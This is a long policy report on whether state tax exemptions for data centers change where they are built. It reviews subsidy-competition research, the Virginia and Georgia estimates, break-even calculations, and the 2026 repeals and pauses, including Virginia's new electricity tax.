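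Yet the tax breaks barely changed where businesses went. In simulations with all the agencies, with county agencies only and with none, about 85 percent of businesses chose the same town each time. If a rival town offered a tax break, the business's preferred town could match it closely enough to remain the first choice. In the published version, Mast (2020) found that limiting which governments could grant tax breaks would lower the total value of the breaks by 30 percent. But many of these businesses were shops, service providers and small local manufacturers that needed to be near a particular place, so they had far less freedom than a company that can choose among 12 areas in seven states.

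The findings are compatible, since the large, mobile projects Slattery studied respond more to subsidies than the small businesses Mast studied. In both cases, much of the spending raises what governments pay for plants without changing where they go. Tim Bartik, an economist who has reviewed many such studies, estimates that typical incentives are decisive for well under half of the projects that receive them.

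### Have states raced to the bottom?

If states undercut one another without limit, business taxes would keep falling toward zero. *A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S.* (Ferrari and Ossa, 2023) estimates how far states are from that point. Its model covers 48 states and treats a subsidy as a payment toward the costs of every business in the state. Companies want to be near suppliers and customers, so a state that attracts some of them gains lower prices and higher wages, partly at other states' expense.

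A state acting alone would do best with a subsidy averaging 9.6 percent of business costs. This would raise its real income by 2.2 percent on average and lower real income in the other states by about 0.2 percent. If all 48 states responded in this way, subsidies would total about $475 billion a year, compared with an estimated $45 billion in 2015, and real income would fall by 1.1 percent in the average state. Ending current subsidies would gain the country almost nothing because they are still small. An earlier draft, Ossa (2015), put the possible gain from ending competition as high as 3.9 percent of real income in manufacturing, which shows how much such estimates depend on the model.

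Companies with some control over their prices charge more than their costs, so other businesses buy too little from them. Ferrari and Ossa's results depend heavily on their assumption that the federal government has already corrected this problem. Without that correction, a subsidy war would raise real income in every state. The states' efforts to take companies from one another would roughly cancel out, leaving a nationwide subsidy that offset the high prices. The same mechanism could apply to data centers if nearly every state exempts servers. But Ferrari and Ossa hold the country's total capital fixed, so their model can't show whether such a subsidy would lead companies to invest more.

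Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson tested whether states follow one another's tax cuts, using data on 48 states from 1965 to 2006. Business taxes fell over that period, but this alone doesn't show a race to the bottom, because states also respond to the same recessions and national trends. After allowing for these and for delays in how states react, Chirinko and Wilson found that a state tended to move its taxes on capital in the opposite direction from its competitors, a pattern they called riding on a seesaw. A state that gains investment because its neighbors raise taxes can afford to cut its own.

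The spread of data center exemptions from seven states to 38 looks more like imitation. This is consistent with Chirinko and Wilson's results, which concern state taxes on business investment in general, because a state can copy its neighbor's exemption for one industry while taxing other businesses more. Their results are still a reason not to attribute every similar tax cut to competition, since states may also have adopted exemptions because they all saw the same industry growing.

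In an earlier paper, Chirinko and Wilson found that state investment tax credits increased investment in the states that offered them, but that nearly all of the increase came from other states.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

The studies above mostly assume that companies keep their promises, but a state can win the bidding and never get the plant. In 2017 Wisconsin offered about $3 billion in tax breaks to Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, for a display panel factory in Mount Pleasant. Foxconn said it would invest $10 billion and create up to 13,000 jobs, which put the cost at about $230,000 per job. The legislature's budget analysts estimated that the state would not recover its money until about 2043, even if the company kept its promises.

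Foxconn never built the factory it had described. In 2021 Wisconsin and the company replaced the contract with one worth up to $80 million, in return for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment. The state avoided most of the loss because it paid tax credits only after Foxconn had hired and invested. Local governments had less protection because they had already committed hundreds of millions of dollars to land, roads and water lines. Microsoft later bought part of the land for data centers.

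A sales tax exemption limits this risk, because a company that buys no servers saves no tax. Ohio and Georgia had the opposite problem when companies bought far more than the states had expected.

### Attempts to stop the bidding

Kansas City lies on the border between Kansas and Missouri, and for years each state used tax breaks to draw companies from the other. In 2019 the two states agreed to stop offering incentives for these moves. Both rushed to complete large deals just before the agreement took effect, according to Slattery and Zidar. The agreement addressed the most wasteful kind of bidding, in which jobs move a few miles and the region gains nothing. It would do little to limit bidding for a new data center, because a company building one isn't moving from across the border.

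Wider truces are rare because states have different interests. In Slattery's simulation of a subsidy ban, many states in the Midwest and South lost most of the companies they had attracted with subsidies, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia kept all of theirs or gained more. New York legislators have proposed a ban on subsidies for individual companies and urged other states to do the same. States that rely on subsidies to make up for other disadvantages have little reason to join.

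Agreements among neighboring states may be easier to reach than a national one. Slattery and Zidar cite research finding that if the states in a region set the same taxes, they would get most of the benefit of having every state do so. European Union rules go further and restrict what member governments can give to individual companies.

Opponents of the subsidies have also challenged them in court. In 1998 DaimlerChrysler agreed to expand its Jeep operations in Toledo, Ohio, in return for tax breaks worth about $280 million. Charlotte Cuno and other taxpayers sued, arguing that the tax breaks discriminated against commerce between states. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's investment tax credit because it rewarded a company for expanding in Ohio but not elsewhere. The court upheld the local property tax exemption. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the taxpayers had no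 right to bring the case because their own injury was too uncertain, so it did not decide whether the credit was legal.

The appeals court's reasoning might not have applied to data center exemptions anyway. The court objected to a credit that lowered the tax a company already owed on its business in the state. A sales tax exemption is more like the property tax exemption that the court allowed, since it only removes a tax on new purchases.

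### How data centers differ from factories

A data center provides few of the benefits that made states willing to bid for factories. Volkswagen promised 2,000 jobs and an investment of about $1 billion, while McWard estimates that a typical data center creates 10 to 20 permanent jobs. Among the industries that Slattery and Zidar describe, basic chemicals comes closest to data centers. For the average chemical plant in their data, the company promised 196 jobs and $779 million of investment and received about $187 million in subsidies, or more than $900,000 per job.

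Semiconductor factories are another useful comparison, because they also cost a great deal to equip and need relatively few workers. *Where the CHIPS Fall* (Wu and Liu, 2026) compares Maricopa County, Arizona, where chipmakers have committed about $300 billion, with a weighted mix of similar counties. It finds about 9,700 additional construction jobs and 7,100 in industries that supply the factories. Employment in chipmaking itself did not measurably change, partly because Intel cut jobs while the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC hired more than 3,000 people. Federal grants alone cost about $550,000 per job, though that figure should fall as more of the factories open. But construction jobs end when building stops, and a data center has fewer production jobs to replace them than a chip factory does.

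The 12 percent productivity gain that Greenstone and colleagues found probably doesn't carry over well to data centers either. It was largest where existing factories shared workers and technology with the new plant. A data center has few workers to share, and most customers of the computing it provides are elsewhere. A county may still gain property tax revenue, but that is a different reason to bid, and the gain is easier to calculate in advance.

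Tennessee offered Volkswagen a package with a stated value, so it could compare the price with what it hoped to gain. A state that offers data centers an uncapped exemption can't tell how much it has bid, especially when the exemption covers replacement servers. Because almost any large project qualifies, the state also pays for some that would have come anyway, while a negotiated deal can at least try to target companies that need persuading. For this reason, the broad subsidies Ferrari and Ossa studied are in some ways a better guide to data centers than the negotiated deals Slattery studied.

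Urgency may matter more than either difference. Companies building AI data centers want power as soon as possible, and opening a site a year earlier can be worth far more than a tax break. Suppose that in Slattery's example State A could supply power a year before State B, and that the extra year was worth $100 million to the company. The company would earn $150 million in A. State B's best offer would give it only $140 million, so A would win the plant without paying anything. If both states could supply power at the same time, the company could make them bid against each other as before. Tax breaks should therefore influence the choice between similar sites much more than the choice between a site that has power and one that doesn't.

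The finding most likely to apply to data centers is that companies keep most of the value of a tax break when several places suit them about equally well. The research also gives good reason to expect that a state would lose more projects by ending its tax breaks alone than if all states ended theirs together. It provides almost no evidence on whether tax breaks increase the total amount that companies build. In Slattery's model, the company has already decided to build before it contacts any state, and in the tax competition models, places compete for a fixed amount of capital.

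## Do the tax breaks decide where data centers are built?

Two official studies reached very different estimates of how much data center activity results from state tax breaks. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission, JLARC, credited the state's sales tax exemption with up to 90 percent of the economic activity at the data centers that used it. In December 2025 a study for Georgia's state auditor credited that state's exemption with 30 percent. Whether an exemption pays for itself depends largely on which estimate is more accurate.

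### How Virginia arrived at 90 percent

JLARC hired researchers at the University of Virginia to compare the tax break with the cost of running a data center. JLARC reports that data centers saved about $400 million between fiscal 2010 and 2017, equal to 21 percent of their estimated operating costs over 20 years. The researchers then applied a scale developed by Tim Bartik, which uses an incentive's share of a business's costs to estimate the share of decisions it is likely to change. On that scale, an incentive worth 21 percent of costs is likely to change up to 90 percent of decisions.

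That is about seven times Bartik's median for ordinary incentives. In a 2018 paper, he put their but-for share between 2 and 25 percent, with a median of 12.7 percent across 34 estimates, according to AIER's *Plan of Record*, an outline for a study of data center incentives. The share for the data center exemption is so much higher because the exemption is very large compared with a data center's running costs.

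The result depends heavily on measuring the tax break against operating costs. If $400 million is 21 percent of those costs, the data centers' operating costs over 20 years are about $1.9 billion. But they had already invested about $11.6 billion by fiscal 2017, so the operating costs can't include the buildings and servers. JLARC also reports that the exemption cost $33 per $1,000 of capital investment, or 3.3 percent. The tax break is a much smaller percentage of everything an owner spends, and at that percentage the scale would give a lower share. On the other hand, the 21 percent compares only eight years of savings with 20 years of costs.

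JLARC presented 90 percent as an upper limit based only on costs, and warned that its analysis left out other reasons for choosing a site. This omission is especially serious for Virginia, because Northern Virginia had advantages that few other places could match. A tax break of that size might settle most choices between equally good sites, but many companies would have preferred Northern Virginia even without the tax break.

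JLARC also found that data center investment rose each time Virginia broadened the exemption, but it called this evidence only suggestive because demand for cloud computing was growing at the same time. Its comparison of announced projects with signed agreements suggests that data centers outside the program accounted for about 28 percent of investment and 42 percent of new jobs. Some may have been too small to qualify, but they came to Virginia without the tax break.

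Other studies have repeated the 90 percent figure without testing it. Georgia's first evaluation, in 2022, used it for lack of data. George Mason University's *Data Center Academic Report* (2022) cites it too, and Virginia's tax department still used it in 2026. All three rely on the same calculation. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) gives a similar number, but it measures how much of the industry in Virginia uses the exemption (about 90 percent), whether or not those companies needed it to come.

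### How Georgia arrived at 30 percent

*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study, estimates how much of Georgia's data center activity was due to the exemption. It uses a fixed-effects regression and combines two sources: Georgia's records, which by 2025 covered 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it, and a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states, including those under construction or announced.

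A model of this type has the general form:

data center jobs = state effect + year effect + β × exemption + γ × other conditions + error

The state effect accounts for whatever stays the same in a state over time, such as its distance from major cities or its earthquake risk, and the year effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, such as growing demand for AI. The Georgia study also controlled for electricity prices, the supply of workers, and wages in the data processing industry. The coefficient β shows how data center employment differs when a state offers an exemption, after allowing for everything else in the model.

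This approach has a clear advantage over Virginia's because it uses evidence on where companies actually built. But some of the data are weak. No official statistics count data center workers separately, so Justice and Shepherd estimated employment from the buildings' floor space. They used wages in the data processing industry in place of data center wages, even though JLARC had found that only about 15 percent of Virginia's jobs in that industry were at data centers. The model includes the price of electricity, but not how quickly a utility could supply it.

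A regression can also be misleading if data center growth influences tax policy. If legislators widen an exemption because developers are already arriving, the estimate will be too high because it includes growth that was already under way. If states offer generous exemptions because they are struggling to attract developers, it will be too low. Justice and Shepherd give no range of uncertainty around the 30 percent figure, so it is best to treat it as a rough estimate.

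Justice and Shepherd also studied Minnesota, which has had an exemption since 2011. In *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025), they estimated that the exemption accounted for 50 percent of data center activity there in 2013 but only 24 percent in 2024. They attribute the decline to competition from neighboring states, which adopted exemptions or relaxed the conditions for getting them.

Timing may therefore explain part of the gap between the Virginia and Georgia estimates. Virginia's covers the years to 2017, when fewer states had exemptions, and Georgia's covers a period when most did. But the methods differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to timing. The Virginia study was based on how much money the exemption was worth to a company, while the Georgia study was based on where companies had built. Georgia's estimate has better evidence behind it, and JLARC's 90 percent for Virginia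 is more useful as an upper limit than as a likely value.

### What companies look for in a site

Companies usually compare tax breaks only after they have a short list of sites. They begin by ruling out places prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes, according to Justice and Shepherd's Georgia study, and then look for sites that already have roads, fiber-optic cable, water and power lines. Their main concern is the price and availability of electricity, which accounts for about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses.

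Even if tax breaks come last among a company's considerations, they can decide where it builds, because the sites on a short list tend to be similar in other ways. Data center representatives told JLARC in 2019 that incentives were among their top four considerations, along with infrastructure and utility costs, skilled labor, and a state's attitude to business. All of them said the exemption had been the deciding factor when sites cost about the same to develop and run. Industry sources in Georgia said the lack of a tax break can "kill the deal," though offering one may not be enough to secure it.

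All the companies also told JLARC that Virginia would find it harder to attract and keep data centers if the exemption expired. They typically compare the cost of owning a site over 15 to 20 years, so a planned expiry in 2035 could already affect a decision made in 2024. These companies saved $928 million in fiscal 2023, so they have a strong reason to emphasize the exemption. But they claim only that it can decide between sites that are already close competitors, which is more credible than a claim that taxes matter most.

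Cost data provide a check on this testimony. In 2015, the property firm CBRE compared 30 US data center markets, including Quincy, a Washington town near two hydroelectric dams. Washington JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2017), a review by the state's legislative auditors, gives the cost breakdown.

| Share of total project cost | National average | Quincy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 36% | 41% |
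| Construction | 35% | 38% |
| Power | 13% | 7% |
| Taxes, after incentives | 9% | 9% |
| Staffing | 5% | 6% |
| Land | 2% | 0.5% |

Hardware is the largest cost, but CBRE assumed its pre-tax price was the same everywhere, so it gave no market an advantage. Power costs varied much more. In Quincy, power's share of the project's cost was about 6 percentage points below average. An 8 percent sales tax on hardware would have added about 3 percent to the cost of a project there, so cheap power was worth nearly twice as much as the exemption. These figures predate the AI boom. Hardware is probably a larger share of the cost of an AI data center, so the sales tax matters more than it did in 2015.

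In Walczak's example of a $1 billion data center, the first year's sales tax would equal about 21 months of the assumed profit. A bill that large could easily lead a company to choose one site over another with similar power costs and connection dates.

Fiber and existing clusters also matter, as Northern Virginia's history shows. Data processing firms that worked for the federal government gathered near what is now Dulles airport decades before Virginia had an exemption. In the 1990s an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, opened at Tysons Corner and attracted companies such as AOL and MCI. More fiber followed, and the area became the largest data center market in the world, with 13 percent of global capacity by December 2024. Builders and suppliers gathered there too, which made more data centers easier to build.

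Virginia's exemption applies statewide, so it can't explain why so many data centers chose northern Virginia. From 2009 to 2018, the Richmond area received only about 15 percent of the state's data center investment and the rural Southside about 10 percent. Virginia cut its job requirement from 50 to 25 for data centers in distressed areas, but by 2019 only one company using the exemption, Microsoft, had located in one. JLARC suggested reducing or removing the job requirement in those areas, but other obstacles remained, including shortages of skilled workers and backup fiber routes.

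Results in Georgia have been similar. The state's exemption requires an investment of $250 million in counties with more than 50,000 people, but only $25 million in those with fewer than 30,000. In December 2025 Georgia had 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 announced. Most were in greater Atlanta, where the threshold was highest. The lower minimum has not drawn most projects to rural areas, but it matters little to companies that plan to spend billions anyway.

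Data centers that train AI models may depend less on these clusters. Training doesn't have to happen near customers, so remote areas with enough power and large, flat sites could compete for it, according to JLARC. Taxes might influence the choice among such places more than the choice between a remote county and Northern Virginia. This is an inference from the siting factors, since neither the Virginia nor the Georgia estimate separates training from other uses.

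### When Washington State changed its tax rules

Washington State offers a rough natural experiment because its tax rules changed suddenly while its dams, land and climate stayed the same. By 2007 Microsoft, Yahoo, Intuit and Ask.com had chosen Grant County, which includes Quincy, for data centers. That December the state attorney general agreed with the tax department that data centers could not use the sales tax exemption for manufacturers, because they didn't make a product for sale. Microsoft and Yahoo then stopped construction.

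In 2008 the governor asked for a partial refund of the sales tax on replacement servers, but the bill failed. In 2010 the legislature exempted both original and replacement servers in rural counties. The number of businesses using the exemption rose from five that year to 15 in 2014. Data centers added nearly $1.2 billion to the taxable value of property in Grant and neighboring Douglas counties between 2011 and 2016.

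The halt in construction is good evidence that the two companies cared about the tax. But a recession began in the same month as the attorney general's opinion, so they may have had other reasons to stop. Stopping work also put pressure on the legislature, which considered a tax break within months. The growth after 2010 is harder to interpret, because cloud computing was expanding nationally and the number of businesses using a new exemption is bound to start low.

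Data centers in Washington State didn't qualify for the tax exemption if they began construction between July 2011 and the end of March 2012. Comparing construction during this nine-month gap with construction before and after it isn't a good test of whether the exemption affected where companies built, because a company that expected lawmakers to renew it had good reason to wait. A drop during the gap could reflect a change in when companies started work rather than where they built.

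Washington's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee couldn't find an objective way to measure how much investment the state's data center tax exemption had caused. It recommended continuing the program anyway, because the legislature had set a goal of raising rural property values and tax collections, and both had risen. An advisory commission endorsed that recommendation but urged lawmakers to keep checking whether the benefits exceeded the cost. Several states cut their tax breaks in 2026, which may provide better evidence of how much the breaks affect investment.

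### The share a state needs to break even

Although the true but-for share is uncertain, a state can calculate how high it would have to be for the exemption to pay for itself. Suppose F is the sales tax that companies avoided, R is the revenue the state would gain if every data center had come because of the exemption, and b is the but-for share. The state loses tax only on the projects that would have come anyway, which is (1 − b) × F. It gains revenue only from the others, which is b × R. The two amounts are equal when:

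b = F / (F + R)

Justice and Shepherd estimated that Georgia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state $474.2 million in 2025. They credited the exemption with $41.5 million in state revenue, including $34.6 million from construction and equipment and $6.9 million from operations. That figure assumes that 30 percent of the data center activity would not have come to Georgia without the exemption. If the exemption had caused all of it, the revenue would have been about $138 million. Georgia loses tax only on activity that would have come anyway, so it would break even if the exemption caused about 77 percent of the activity ($474.2 million divided by $612.5 million, the sum of the forgone tax and the $138 million).

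If the tax break attracted 30 percent of the data centers, Georgia lost about $332 million in tax on those that would have come anyway and gained $41.5 million from the rest, for a net loss of about $290 million. Justice and Shepherd's table shows a larger loss, $432.6 million, because it counts all the forgone tax as lost. They acknowledge elsewhere that a state could not have collected sales tax from a data center that did not come. At 90 percent, the share that Georgia assumed in 2022, the state would have gained about $77 million.

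The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' summary, *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), uses the same revenue figures but reports a fiscal return of 4 percent. Dividing $41.5 million by $474.2 million gives about 9 percent, so the summary's figure appears to be wrong. The full study's figures for other years imply similar break-even points, about 80 percent for 2024 and 75 percent for its 2030 projections.

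The same formula gives different results elsewhere, mainly because the studies count different taxes.

| State and period | Sales tax forgone | Revenue if the exemption caused everything | Break-even share | Revenue counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2025 | $474.2 million | $138 million | 77% | State only |
| Washington, fiscal 2016 | $57.4 million | $21.9 million | 72% | State and local property tax |
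| Virginia, yearly average, fiscal 2010–2017 | $52.2 million | $41.9 million | 55% | State only |
| Virginia, fiscal 2024–2025 investments | $3.2 billion | $5.3 billion over five years | 38% | State and local |

Washington's auditors used the same method to publish their own break-even share of 72.4 percent. The older Virginia figure comes from JLARC's finding that the exemption returned 72 cents in state revenue per dollar forgone, assuming a but-for share of 90 percent. The newer Virginia figure is much lower because it also counts local property tax.

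Georgia's 77 percent break-even share leaves out local taxes. Counties and cities also give up some sales tax, but they collect property tax. Justice and Shepherd examined four large projects near Atlanta and described a typical complex worth $2.28 billion. It would owe $33.6 million a year in local property tax before tax breaks and $27.8 million after them. Counting this revenue would lower the break-even share for the state and its localities together.

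The calculation also leaves out what governments may have to spend on roads, water systems and other services. Including that spending would raise the break-even share. The share would be lower if some companies could have used Georgia's second exemption instead, because the main one would then have cost the state less than $474.2 million.

Despite these uncertainties, Georgia's estimated share of 30 percent is so far below what the state needs to break even that a moderate error in either number wouldn't change the conclusion about state revenue. On their recent investments, Virginia and its localities would lose money if the share were Georgia's 30 percent and gain substantially if it were JLARC's 90 percent.

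### Why one state's gain may not raise the national total

A but-for share can be used to estimate how many data centers a state would lose without its tax break, but not how many the country would lose. Suppose companies plan to build 100 data centers and two states, A and B, are equally attractive. The invented numbers below show what happens when 20 projects move to whichever state has the only exemption.

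| Which states have an exemption | Data centers in A | Data centers in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A only | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| B only | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If both states have an exemption and only A repeals its own, A would lose 20 of its 50 data centers, so its but-for share is 40 percent. B's share is the same. A study of either state would therefore find that the exemption had a large effect. But if both states repealed their exemptions together, each would keep its 50 data centers.

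This example also complicates the Minnesota estimate. When only A has an exemption, it has 20 more data centers than it would if neither state had one. That advantage disappears once B copies the exemption, so compared with a country without exemptions, A's exemption would appear to have stopped working. But A would now lose 40 percent of its data centers by repealing it alone, up from 29 percent (20 out of 70) before B copied it.

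The falling share that Justice and Shepherd report for Minnesota fits the first way of measuring better than the second. If they did measure it the first way, their 24 percent may understate what Minnesota would lose by repealing its exemption while its neighbors kept theirs, and so may Georgia's 30 percent. Matching a rival's exemption can be worthwhile for a state even if it ends up with no more data centers than it had before the competition began.

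The example assumes that companies will build 100 data centers whatever the tax, and the state estimates can't test that assumption. Bartik's scale is about where a business locates. A fixed-effects regression compares states, and its year effects remove any change that all states share. If exemptions across the country led companies to build more everywhere, the regression would count at least part of that increase as a year effect, not an effect of the tax breaks.

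## What happened when states cut back the tax breaks in 2026?

Maine was the only state to repeal all of its data center tax breaks in 2026. Several others stopped granting new ones or made them less generous. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption after months of deadlock, but began taxing the electricity that data centers use.

### Virginia's budget fight

Democrats controlled both houses of Virginia's legislature and the governor's office in 2026, but they disagreed about the state's tax exemption for data centers. In February the Senate's finance committee approved a two-year budget that would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, more than eight years early. Louise Lucas, who chairs the committee, called that date "firm as concrete," according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The House wanted to keep the exemption through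 2035 for data centers that met clean energy standards, and its budget assumed no new revenue from the change.

Repealing Virginia's tax exemption for data centers would have raised more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years, according to *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that wants data centers to pay more. The repeal would have applied for 18 months of the two-year budget, and companies buying equipment at the fiscal 2025 rate would have owed about $2.9 billion over those months. The institute doesn't explain why the estimate was so much lower. Officials may have expected some purchases to remain exempt, payments to start late, or companies to buy less in Virginia.

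House leaders and Governor Abigail Spanberger objected mainly that repeal would damage Virginia's reputation with businesses. Spanberger's office was wary of "going back on Virginia's commitments" to companies that had invested there, Fortune (2026) reported. In March, Luke Torian, the House's chief budget writer, announced that the deadline had passed without an agreement. He said the Senate would not finalize a budget without repeal, according to Virginia Business.

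By the time a special session opened in the spring, Lucas and Torian had agreed to seek $1.6 billion more from data centers over two years, but they had not agreed on how to raise it. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said it had offered $1.1 billion and that legislative leaders had rejected the offer, according to SWVA Today's *Va. budget leaders look for $1.6 billion from data centers*.

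On June 16, two weeks before the state's budget deadline, Virginia's Senate stopped insisting on repeal and proposed a fee on data centers' diesel generators (Bloomberg Law, *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*, 2026). Within a week, the two chambers settled on an electricity tax instead (Aton, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, 2026).

The tax can raise at most $1.2 billion over two years, only $100 million more than the industry said it had offered and $400 million less than Lucas and Torian had wanted. The industry's offer also included hundreds of millions of dollars in recurring revenue, while the electricity tax expires after two years. But the industry made its offer while the Senate was threatening repeal, so the threat probably brought the state a good deal of money.

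### How the electricity tax works

Virginia's tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on all the electricity that data centers use from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2028. Whoever is responsible for the utility account owes it, under the General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Operators that generate their own power owe it too, so they can't avoid the tax by installing gas turbines. The state first collected the tax in September 2026.

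The state can keep no more than $600 million a year. Any extra goes into a separate fund, and the following year the state refunds it to operators in proportion to what each paid, minus administrative costs. The electricity use at which the cap takes effect is:

$600 million ÷ $0.011 per kilowatt-hour ≈ 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year

That equals a constant demand of about 6.2 gigawatts. Virginia's data centers used 3.583 gigawatts in 2024, according to utility testimony reported by Virginia Business. At that level all year, they would use about 31 billion kilowatt-hours and owe $345 million in tax. Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, put data center demand at about 5 gigawatts in 2025, which would mean a tax of about $480 million. Dominion expects demand to reach 10 gigawatts by 2035.

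These estimates are rough. Dominion doesn't serve every data center in Virginia, but its figure may be a peak rather than a yearly average. Collections could come close to the cap or pass it before the tax expires.

Above the cap, the effective tax rate falls as the industry grows. If data centers used 70 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, they would pay $770 million and later get back about $170 million. Their net tax would be about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour.

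The electricity tax can raise at most $600 million a year, which is only 31 percent of the $1.94 billion that companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. The savings can keep growing as companies buy more servers.

The two taxes also affect investment differently, because a company owes sales tax on servers when it equips a new site but owes the electricity tax only once the site is running. The Uptime Institute sees Virginia's electricity tax as a way for governments to keep their incentives for new investment while collecting more from data centers already in operation. A data center that opens in July 2028 would pay the tax only if lawmakers extended it. The tax is therefore a weak reason to avoid starting a project in Virginia, though companies may well expect an extension or a harsher measure. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity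 Consumption Tax*, advises operators planning long-term investments to consider further changes to the state's tax rules.

### Virginia's unfinished review

The budget deal also ordered the Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy, which has six members from each chamber, to study the exemption. The subcommittee must look at what other states have done and recommend ways to raise revenue directly from data centers, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee. The subcommittee had published no recommendations by early December, and its report is due on December 15, 2026.

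Torian and Lucas, the main opponents in the budget fight, now lead the study as chair and vice chair. At the first meeting in August, Lucas said, "I don't intend to back down on this issue," WTVR (2026) reported. Torian still opposed ending the exemption early. The positions may have shifted since. *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center* (Kutner, 2026) reported that in October, Delegate Vivian Watts, whose chamber had refused repeal, called the exemption a "Trojan horse" and said lawmakers had "leverage we never had before."

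New figures from JLARC's staff helped the case for repeal in November. Companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 through 2025, while the activity attracted by the exemption brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, according to Potomac Local News. That is a return of 22 cents per dollar, less than half the 48 cents JLARC estimated in December 2024. Both figures count only state revenue, not the property tax that some counties collect from data centers. Legislators from those counties will also vote on whatever the subcommittee recommends.

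### What other states did

Bills to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks passed in eight states in 2026 and failed in 17, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which supports repeal. Governors also acted on their own. The table groups the main changes by type.

| Type of change | States |
|---|---|
| Full repeal | Maine |
| Pause on tax breaks | Arizona, Illinois, Massachusetts, Ohio and Oregon |
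| Exclusion from a general incentive program | Nebraska |
| Narrower tax break | Alabama, Washington and, in 2025, Minnesota |
| New tax, with the tax break kept | Virginia |
| Repeal bill failed | North Carolina, among others |

Maine's repeal may have a limited effect. The bill debated in March would have excluded data centers that begin operating on or after July 1, 2026 from the state's tax exemptions for business equipment, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers hear broad concerns about data‑center incentives* (2026), an automated summary of a committee hearing. If the final law kept that date, existing data centers still get the tax breaks. Maine is also a small market, so the repeal affects few projects.

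Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed a repeal of the state's data center tax exemption in 2025 and then paused the exemption in 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities and Walczak both describe the 2026 action as a pause in the tax break, which would leave companies free to build and pay the tax. Some accounts make it sound like a ban on building, such as the Commonwealth Institute's, which groups Ohio with Utah as states where governors acted to pause or regulate data center development.

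The governors of Illinois and Massachusetts paused their states' data center tax breaks too. Nebraska's governor blocked data centers from the state's main business incentive program but did not repeal every tax break they can use. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that these governors' actions are temporary and easier to undo than a law. In Oregon, the legislature ordered the pause, which lasts while the state studies the issue.

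Of the states that narrowed their tax breaks, Washington made the change most likely to affect existing data centers quickly. It ended the exemption for replacement servers but kept it for equipment in new data centers. Alabama shortened how long companies can claim its tax breaks. Minnesota had already ended its exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025 but kept the one for equipment.

In North Carolina, a bill to repeal the data center tax breaks turned into a bill to repeal property tax exemptions for solar energy. New York lawmakers proposed capping how much a single project could receive, and Iowa lawmakers proposed requiring the state to report the revenue it loses to the tax breaks.

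Texas did not change its tax break in 2026, but what it does next may matter more than all the other states' cuts. In June, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and grid operator to recommend ways to oversee data center growth more closely, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Abbott also proposed ending the sales tax exemption for data centers. *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing in July showed the exemption will be a major target when the legislature meets in 2027, and warns that existing projects could lose it too.

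### Why existing agreements slow the effect

Lawmakers who end a tax break often let companies that already have it keep it, which is called grandfathering. This can delay most of a repeal's effect for years, because companies with existing agreements keep buying servers tax-free.

Suppose companies with agreements buy $8 billion of equipment a year. Companies without agreements buy $1 billion in the first year after repeal, $2 billion in the second, and so on up to $5 billion in the fifth. If the tax rate is 6 percent and nobody changes their plans, the two kinds of repeal raise the following amounts.

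| Year after repeal | Existing agreements keep the exemption | Everyone pays the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $540 million |
| 3 | $180 million | $660 million |
| 5 | $300 million | $780 million |

The gap would be wider if existing agreements also covered new buildings, as they would have under the Ohio repeal that DeWine vetoed. Virginia requires only one agreement per locality, even from a company with several sites there. A similar rule could let the largest operators keep expanding tax-free where they already build, while smaller companies and new arrivals would be the first to pay the tax.

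Virginia's standard exemption runs to 2035, but a 2023 law lets companies keep it until 2040 if they invest at least $35 billion and create 1,000 jobs, or until 2050 if they invest at least $100 billion and create 2,500 jobs. The law put into effect a deal with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, for at least $35 billion of data centers. The Senate approved the final version by 36 votes to 4, with Lucas in favor.

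No court has decided whether Virginia could legally end these benefits early. State Senator Richard Stuart, a budget negotiator, argued that the agreements acknowledge that lawmakers can change state policy, and that one legislature can't bind the next. JLARC had warned in 2024 that denying Amazon the longer exemption could affect its agreement with the state and lead to legal challenges.

Amazon sued King George County, Virginia, in 2025 over another data center dispute. It had bought more than 800 acres there for $169 million and spent another $6 million on the project before a new county board voted to withdraw from a performance agreement and renegotiate. Amazon argued that it had a right to build under the zoning it had relied on. The case concerns zoning, not sales tax, but it shows that a company that has already invested in a site may fight for its original terms rather than leave.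 Stuart became the county's attorney at the meeting where the board reconsidered the deal, and so was not a neutral judge of how binding such agreements are.

The argument for honoring agreements is strongest where a company has already spent money because of them. It is weaker for servers the company won't buy until the 2030s and for buildings it hasn't yet planned. A state could protect the investments already made and tax the later ones, but it would have to write that distinction into the law.

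When a state leaves existing agreements in place, cutting a tax break affects companies' plans sooner than it affects tax revenue. A company looking for its first site in Ohio has to account for the pause immediately. If companies expect a repeal, some will also hurry to sign agreements before it takes effect. The number of new projects could then jump and later drop, even if the total built is the same.

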